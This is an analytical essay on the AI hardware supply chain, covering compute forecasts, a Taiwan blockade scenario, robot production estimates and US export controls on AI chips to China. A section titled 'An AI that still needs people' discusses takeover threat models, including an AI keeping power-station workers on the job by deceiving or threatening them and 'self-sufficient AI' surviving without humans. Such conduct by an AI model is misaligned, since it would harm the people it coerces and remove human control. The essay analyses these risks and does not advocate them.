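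Akimitsu points out that the most concentrated suppliers are mostly out of national regulators' reach, which may be another reason analyses omit them. But governments have found ways to regulate foreign suppliers. Under the EU's Battery Regulation, a company that sells batteries in Europe must meet certain requirements for how they were made, and it passes these on to its suppliers by contract. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* proposes the same approach for chips. The United States applies its export controls to many foreign-made products. Foreign suppliers are harder to inspect, but that is a poor reason to leave them out of an analysis.

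Secrecy makes it hard to trace a particular chip or to measure workers' exposure to chemicals. Muldoon and colleagues report that many companies treat the names of their suppliers as a strategic secret. Chemical makers also withhold ingredients. A 2020 study, cited in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, found that a third of the chemical products in the chip workplaces it surveyed contained at least one trade-secret ingredient. But some information is public, such as which countries produce gallium and what SK hynix tells investors about its memory, so secrecy explains rough figures much better than it explains the absence of any figures.

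Some scholars look for a deeper cause of this omission in how people see machines. Karl Marx used "commodity fetishism" to describe the tendency to treat value as a natural property of goods, when it comes from relations between the people who make and exchange them. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg has extended the idea to machines since the 1990s. He argues that a machine seems productive in itself but can run only because its owners obtain resources and labour from elsewhere at prices that hide how much land, energy and working time went into them. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) makes a related argument by describing particular places, including a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse.

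This may well explain why "the cloud" sounds weightless and why ChatGPT users rarely think of substations. As an explanation of what experts write, it is hard to test, because any omission seems to confirm it. It also doesn't explain why AI policy specialists write far more about accelerators than about helium, since neither is visible in a finished chatbot. A more ordinary explanation is that officials can count accelerators and require licences for them, so they ask for advice about them.

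For academic research, the most convincing explanation is the separation between disciplines. Muldoon and colleagues list separate literatures on data labelling, data centres, minerals, model development and electronic waste, and find few references between them. This fits the coverage, in which facts familiar to one group are missing from the work of another. By contrast, Nvidia's simultaneous deals for packaging, substrates and testing show that the companies have no such separation. A citation study would show how separate the academic disciplines are.

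### The semiconductor workshop

*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* describes an attempt to bring some of these groups together at a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025. Nine of the 18 invited experts came from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Thirteen people took part in the group exercises on the first day and eleven on the second, so only about six can have taken part on both days.

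On the first day, the groups matched problems to stages of the chip supply chain, rated how likely and how serious each problem was, and proposed remedies. On the second, they imagined the industry in 2030 and beyond, described an ideal future and listed what governments, companies and others would have to do to reach it. Four researchers then analysed the worksheets and notes. They sorted the recommendations into eleven areas and the problems into nine, including environmental damage, industrial espionage and human rights.

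Many of the problems overlapped, and the researchers grouped the overlaps into three tensions. First, countries that build their own chip factories for security duplicate plants that exist elsewhere, which increases the industry's total use of water, energy and long-lasting chemicals. Second, secrecy about suppliers protects business interests but also hides pollution and poor working conditions. Third, high costs and export controls keep smaller and poorer countries out of chipmaking, so they have little say in how AI develops.

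The workshop participants' proposals included a colour-coded label showing the emissions from making a device, cooperation agreements between chipmaking regions, and funding to spread expertise. The label is the most developed idea, but it would need emissions data that chipmakers often don't publish. The participants didn't work out what any of the measures would cost.

The workshop is weak evidence that governance analysts neglect hardware, because the participants weren't there to assess that. The researchers base the claim on their own reading of the literature, and the three tensions are also their interpretation. Most participants were based in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, few were women, and nobody represented the communities around mines and factories. Infineon and Sony, which both make semiconductors, helped organise the workshop.

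The first tension still shows what specialists can miss when they work apart. A security analyst would count a second chip factory in Europe as protection against a crisis in Taiwan, and an environmental analyst would count it as extra water use and pollution. A government deciding whether to subsidise the factory needs both assessments.

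## Whether leaving it out biases risk assessment

The argument that leaving out chips, power and materials distorts assessments of AI risk has four steps:

1. More capable AI systems will need large amounts of these inputs.
2. The supply of these inputs may speed up or slow down during the years an assessment covers.
3. Many assessments extend past capability trends into the future by date alone.
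4. Leaving out something that affects the outcome biases the estimate.

Few people dispute that more capable systems will need more hardware. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first developer of a vastly superhuman AI would gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On this view, AI itself may overcome shortages of compute and energy, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of chips. That is still a forecast about supply, and an optimistic one, because making more chips also requires building clean rooms.

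Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed once. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The evidence that many assessments extend trends by date alone is weaker. Several prominent forecasts model the hardware, and nobody seems to have counted how many risk assessments don't. The best-known trend plotted by date is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a forecaster can easily extend that trend to a future date without considering chips.

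The last step needs a condition. Suppose that the horizon depends on effective compute, with A for algorithmic efficiency and C for physical compute:

log horizon = constant + γ × (log A + log C)

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds. If A and C both grow at steady rates, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line over time, and an analyst who has never heard of TSMC will forecast it correctly. The forecast goes wrong when one of the rates changes:

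error after T years = γ × (assumed growth − actual growth) × T

Growth here means the yearly increase in log A + log C. Leaving out supply therefore does little harm in a one-year forecast but may do a lot in a ten-year one. If supply is as likely to exceed the trend as to fall short of it, the central date may still be about right, but the forecaster will be too confident in it.

### What a test, a forecast and a policy need

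A laboratory can test whether a finished model can write working malware by asking it to write some, and the result doesn't depend on how many chips TSMC makes next year. To estimate the harm, though, the laboratory also needs to know the attacker's computing capacity. An attacker with 20 accelerators and one with 20,000 may have the same model, but only the second can attack thousands of networks at once.

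A forecast of future models needs an assumption about supply, even if it is only that supply will keep growing as before. If the forecaster states that assumption, readers can check it.

Policy is harder because it can change the supply it depends on. Suppose a legislature expects dangerous models in 2030 and gives developers until 2029 to install safeguards. If it also limits new data centres, those models may arrive later, or in another country. The economist Robert Lucas made the general point in 1976 that a statistical pattern that held under one policy may fail under the next.

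### Forecasts that include supply

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from 2024, is the most thorough early attempt. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, some 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
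|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (short pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency, the unavoidable delay in each training step | Networks like those of 2024 | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

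The power estimate, for example, starts from the 27 MW that Llama's cluster needed. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient, simpler number formats to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW.

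Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. It expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to hold back chip output. It expected wafers to be plentiful enough, because two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity.

By 2026 the order looked different. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption," according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Wei has less reason to exaggerate a shortage than a memory maker does, because admitting one invites his customers to try Samsung or Intel. Power also grew faster than the study assumed. The study's central projection was that American AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. The IEA's figure for purpose-built AI sites rose tenfold in two years to 17 GW, though it covers the whole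 world and so is only a rough comparison.

None of this refutes the forecast for 2030. The largest training run has to grow about 3.3-fold a year, slower than the recent trend, to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the hardware estimates for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Dean multiplied a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly gain in production. At that rate, the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

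So far his totals have held up well. He projected 18 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a count of more than 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were new that year. If additions then grew 2.5-fold, another 25 million arrived in 2026:

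stock at the end of 2026 = 15 million + 2.5 × 10 million = 40 million

Dean's figure is the same, although he had called wafers very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. A forecast can therefore be right about the total while misidentifying what limits it. That mistake matters little to someone estimating a date, but a great deal to an official choosing which factory to subsidise.

Agreement between forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work, so it would probably repeat any mistake in his assumptions. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* is less optimistic about hardware than *AI 2027* and predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, an increase like the one in the about six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

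Money can limit supply too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings, so a forecast of chip supply also has to assume that lenders and investors will keep providing money.

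### How much supply changes the dates

The clearest estimate of what happens when a forecaster adds supply comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on experiments, and experiments on compute. After a while, algorithmic efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute:

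growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute for training and for experiments both grow half as fast, A and C both grow half as fast, and so does the time horizon.

They then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which slow down around 2028. On the old trend, AI agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

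As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods for every model in a family. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, after allowing for differences between families and tests. The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive.

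The paper's projected dates may already be too late. METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, faster than the seven-month trend in the paper. Unless compute growth sped up to match, the fixed ratio between compute and horizon no longer held.

Faster progress can also make a slowdown in supply matter less. Suppose that a milestone is six doublings away and that horizon growth falls to half its speed after two years. If the horizon initially doubles every seven months, it would reach the milestone in 42 months without the slowdown. With the slowdown, the first 24 months bring 3.4 doublings and the other 2.6 take 14 months each, for a total of 60 months, a delay of a year and a half. If the horizon initially doubles every four months, all six doublings happen within the first two years, so the slowdown causes no delay.

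Some slowdown at the frontier seems likely, because leading developers can't keep increasing their compute faster than the chip industry adds capacity. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while new chip capacity has grown 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A company can take chips from other users, lengthen its training runs or serve fewer customers, but all of these have limits.

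How much that delays progress depends on what happens to algorithms. The next table starts from the 15-fold yearly growth in the frozen-hardware example and cuts the hardware part from fivefold to 2.5-fold.

| Algorithmic progress after hardware slows | Growth of effective compute | Time for an advance that the old trend puts four years away |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up to 6-fold a year | 15-fold | 4 years |
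| Stays at 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 4.7-fold | 7 years |

The old trend is exactly right in the first row, even though its author ignored a halving of hardware growth. The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* models hardware in detail and still predicts very rapid change, because it expects AI researchers to find better algorithms quickly. A forecaster who includes supply therefore still has to decide how far AI labour can replace compute in research, and the evidence on that is poor.

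### Dangers that a capability trend misses

If hardware supply slowed, forecasts that simply extend past trends would predict AI advances too early. But leaving out hardware can also lead analysts to underestimate risks involving conflict, concentrated power and services that depend on AI.

Anyone who accepts the dominance doctrine has a motive to stop a rival before it finishes, and chip factories and data centres are obvious targets. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly winning, partly to avoid last-ditch attempts at sabotage. An assessment that tracks only model capabilities would not show which factories a state might attack, or when.

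Chips also affect who holds power, since a company with more of them can run more copies of its models. Dean expects each of the two or three largest developers to have roughly 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, up from about half a million in early 2025.

If hospitals, banks or government offices replace staff with AI, they need someone else's AI chips to function. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. With little capacity to spare, losing even a tenth of the chips would leave some customers without service. Europe 2031 argues that a continent with a meaningful share of the world's AI compute would be harder to cut off, because foreign firms and governments would hesitate to restrict its access.

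So an analyst who ignores supply may expect dangerous AI too early and still underestimate the damage from an interruption.

### A blockade of Taiwan

A Chinese blockade would stop fuel from reaching Taiwan as well as chips from leaving it. Wccftech's *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a Black Swan for Chips* reports that Taiwan holds enough liquefied natural gas for only 11 days and that TSMC accounts for more than 10% of the island's electricity use. The figures are second-hand, but they suggest that chip production could stop within weeks even if no factory were damaged. TSMC kept producing after Qatar's gas exports stopped in 2026, but tankers from other countries could still reach Taiwan.

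In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that if Taiwan's contract chip factories were lost, other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace them. That estimate covers all kinds of chips and predates the AI boom.

In an illustrative scenario, 40 million H100 equivalents are installed at the end of 2026. Yearly additions would keep growing 2.5-fold a year without a blockade, but would fall to a tenth of their 2026 level with one. The remaining supply would come from TSMC's American factory, Samsung and Intel. The scenario assumes that no installed chips fail.

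| End of year | Stock without a blockade | Stock with a blockade from January 2027 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 million | 40 million | 100% |
| 2027 | 102 million | 42.5 million | 42% |
| 2028 | 259 million | 45 million | 17% |

If twice as much production survived, the 2027 share would rise only from 42% to 44%. The comparison for 2028 probably overstates the loss, because Dean expects chip production to grow more slowly after 2027 even in peacetime.

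Most of the loss is therefore growth that never happens, while the existing chips keep working. According to an essay by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, an AI chip lasts five to seven years. Of the 40 million H100 equivalents, about 25 million would be less than a year old when the blockade began, so most of the stock could run until 2031 or later.

A blockade wouldn't immediately stop developers from training stronger models. A tenth of the chip stock, running for 100 days at 40% of its peak rate, could do 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 28 times the compute of Grok 4. The run would probably have to span several sites. The largest data centre had 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record doubles about every seven months, which implies that the largest will have fewer than two million by the end of 2026.

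The developer would also need to take those chips from other users. Governments would probably reserve some for military use, prices would rise, and small companies and ordinary customers would lose access first. For the first year or two, a blockade might do more to concentrate AI than to stop it. After that, with little new hardware, frontier progress would depend mostly on algorithms.

### A cut-off after a dangerous model exists

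Stopping the supply of new chips does much less to reduce risk once someone has trained a dangerous model. In Dean's scenario, a leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. The company would have 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents, so each copy would need roughly one. This figure assumes large efficiency gains and chips specialised for inference, and Dean warns that this part of his forecast depends heavily on the scenario. But even if each copy needed ten times as much hardware, a million copies would use only a quarter of the stock installed by the end of 2026.

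The existing chips would also become more useful. The price study that Tadepalli uses suggests that the compute needed to run a model of fixed capability falls 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could run about ten times as many equally capable copies after two years.

Cutting off the supply of new chips would still slow the training of a more capable successor and limit growth in the total number of copies, but it would do little to stop someone from misusing the existing model. To assess that danger, analysts need to know who controls the installed chips and whether anyone could switch them off, and data on factory output would help them little.

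### An AI that still needs people

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans would be committing suicide. People run the power stations, make the spare parts and maintain a chip supply chain in which much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers. For present systems this is plainly right, and electricity would be a more urgent problem than chips:

time an AI could run without people = shortest of (fuel and repairs for power stations, spare parts for data centres, life of the chips)

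The chips might last for years, but many power stations would stop within days or weeks without fuel deliveries and repairs.

This is a much stronger reason to expect a delay before extinction than to expect humans to stay in charge. Amadori and colleagues describe one way people could lose control, by gradually handing economic, political and social functions to AI systems. An AI with that much control would have reason to keep its power-station workers alive and on the job, and might do so by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

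In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything humans do, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

The dependence still gives people some leverage, since workers can strike or shut down a plant. Lee thinks an AI-run society would need far more than a few thousand people, probably tens of millions, spread across mines, forests and cable networks around the world. That many people could stop it if they acted together. But they would have to recognise the danger, and a local strike would do little to stop an AI that could replace any one group of workers.

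Automation could eventually remove the leverage. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR introduced the idea of "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines, power stations and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

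Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their software is poor, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, especially the hands, batteries and cost of repairs. He points out that the sidewalk delivery robots he saw working well six years earlier still haven't spread everywhere.

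They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but never write down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because chip production is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is more convincing for TSMC's factories than for their thousands of less profitable suppliers, which have less reason to pay for the training. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots. She also thinks that a superintelligent AI might skip humanoids and develop tiny self-replicating machines, a possibility that factory data can't confirm or rule out.

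Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none go to other uses.

They then imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They consider producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They don't account for robots building other robots, which would speed up production later.

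Todd (2025) is far more optimistic. He thinks manufacturers could make a billion robots a year within about five years by converting car factories and other plants. To get from 10 million a year after three years to a billion after five, production would have to grow tenfold in each of the last two years. The fastest growth among the historical cases that Denain and Rivière collected was 4.65-fold a year, for American synthetic rubber in the Second World War. Production might grow faster if robots build robots, but there is no precedent for this.

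Even the slower estimate is compatible with Cotra's ten years if capable robots arrive soon, because 10 million robots a year would add up to tens of millions by the mid-2030s. But as Lee points out, the total also depends on how long each robot lasts. At 10 million a year, the total would level off at 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, but at 10 million if each lasted one year.

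## What export controls on chips have done

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to cut off China's supply of new AI chips but not other countries', whereas a blockade of Taiwan would cut off everyone's. The rules are issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences. BIS says they aim to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips that matter for military advantage.

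### What the controls cover

| What the United States restricts | What China finds harder | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Buying the best chips | Smuggling, renting abroad, Chinese chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Building its own accelerators | Old stocks, Chinese memory |
| Chipmaking machines | Making advanced dies and memory | Machines bought earlier, Chinese machines |
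| Foundry services | Having TSMC make Chinese designs | Front companies, Chinese foundries |

Most of these products come from outside the United States. The US government can restrict them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to foreign-made items if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC etches wafers with American machines and makes chips that customers designed with American software, so it needs a US licence to ship an advanced accelerator to China. In 2020 the US government used the rule to cut off TSMC's supply of chips to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.

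In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the reach of US export controls. It added two foreign direct product rules and the first controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The memory controls also apply to South Korean manufacturers because they use American machines. ASML's machines also fall under Dutch law, and the Netherlands has never allowed the company to sell an EUV machine to China.

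### From the H800 to the H200

Nvidia quickly designed around the first chip controls. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links. The resulting H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as an H100 and was legal to sell in China for about a year.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed. Its main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP):

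TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation
H100: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, 15% of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth was slightly higher. This made the H20 much better at inference than expected from its TPP. The US government required licences for it in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying it.

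In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the far stronger H200. BIS then said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider applications case by case. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves the United States. According to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the United States raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time.

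The rule made it easier to get a licence for a data centre in China than for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for which BIS still expected to refuse licences.

US approval did not guarantee that chips would be delivered. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* refers to US approval for nearly 900,000 AI chips, but CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that by November 2026 Nvidia was "no longer shipping" chips such as the H200 to China.

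### The November 2026 rule

The easiest way round the controls was for Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's newest chips to rent them in data centres abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Singapore company Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). That would buy about 120,000 accelerators at the $40,000 each assumed in the electricity example. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed of sending some of the chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive,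 Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) four days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. It took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment, because it is an interim final rule. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

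Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, certain customers access to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau, China or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

The threshold works out as follows for H100s:

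Chips = 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758
Training compute in 100 days = 758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This assumes 40% utilisation, as in the earlier training example. Four of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks, each holding 72 accelerators, exceed the threshold. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double the FLOP, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

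A data centre at the threshold of 758 H100s draws about 1 MW, which is tiny by frontier standards. It would need more than 50 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, but only a little over four months to match the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. The threshold therefore allows useful research and the training of mid-sized models, but stops frontier training runs.

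Splitting a large cluster across several buildings does not avoid the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Ten sites used for a single training run would almost certainly count together, but ten unrelated rentals for separate experiments might not. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on what suppliers know about how customers use the chips.

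The rule makes suppliers do much of that work. A seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The licence requirement can also apply to chips that arrived years ago, if the operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

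The rule also tightens two other ways of getting computing power.

| Route | Change in November 2026 | What remains possible without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | Licence above 12 million TPP | Smaller rentals; data centres in the United States |
| Sending chips on to China through another country | Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Exports to these five countries for American-owned companies, with monthly reports |
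| Having a foreign foundry make a Chinese design | Fewer ways to show that a chip is exempt | Chips below the control thresholds |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, which is missing from BIS's summary. The law firm says the foundry checks will disrupt Israeli chip designers, who can't use one of the simpler ways to qualify.

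One potentially large exemption lets companies rent any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos or products, as long as they use it for nothing else and someone files a report. The same chips can train language models, and it is hard to tell from outside which of the two a company is using them for.

The rule does not cover American data centres because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore face tighter limits on renting chips in Malaysia than in Texas. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access more generally.

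The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. That rule would have divided the world into tiers with different access to chips and controlled the weights of some models. It would have let a single customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, but it applies only to computing power that restricted companies rent, so most customers worldwide face no such limit.

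BIS also claims that large rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal. Its 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads this as including a data centre where such companies use more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. As recently as May 2026, BIS guidance on the same requirement dealt with chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign branches (Tolomia, 2026). If BIS enforces its new reading, operators could face penalties for contracts they thought were lawful.

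### Losing rented and smuggled chips

The rule first affected plans for 2027. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, wanted to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, and bankers began to reconsider financing the purchase. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. Executives seldom volunteer that a product may be late, which makes his statement more credible.

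CNA cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China lost all of it, total compute would fall by a factor of 1.5. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth in world chip capacity, this amounts to a delay of about five months:

ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44 years

That probably understates the effect on the strongest models, because Chinese developers have used overseas data centres to get access to large clusters of chips they can't buy at home. But some rentals will get licences, and others will escape notice. Hindustan Times reports that companies are considering renting American and European data centres through local firms without obvious ties to China.

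Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that China has several large clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these clusters fall far short of what developers need for training.

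The controls leaked a great deal, but China still did not get close to equal access to chips. Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of large AI clusters found 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, and it counted clusters by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) likewise puts the two countries' combined share at about 90%.

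### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei has to fill most of the gap, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how many chips it makes. Jeffrey Kessler, then head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

Counts of Huawei's sales can also overstate China's own production. By widely quoted estimates, TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's accelerators because a customer ordered them without revealing who they were for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to this kind of problem with stricter checks for foundries, and the November rule tightened them again.

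SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes dies for Huawei without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It uses deep-ultraviolet light and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more dies.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips, each doing about 80% as much arithmetic as an H100.

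Accelerators = 2,000,000 / 8 = 250,000
H100 equivalents = 250,000 × 0.8 = 200,000

That is less than 1% of the 25 million H100 equivalents that the world probably added in 2026. Huawei could make more than this for a while, because Chinese companies had bought millions of foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls. Huawei has also announced memory of its own design. The calculation is therefore a rough guide to what Chinese memory alone could support, and real output may have been considerably higher.

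Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to SemiAnalysis, one of its systems links 384 Ascend chips and does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It also uses about four times as much electricity, which China can supply. But it needs more than five times as many stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make, so adding more chips worsens the memory shortage.

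### DeepSeek and the gap between models

People who think the controls failed most often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that was built on V3 and came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests.

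DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3's success therefore shows the weakness of the first export rule more than the effect of the later ones. The $5.6 million cost figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and failed experiments.

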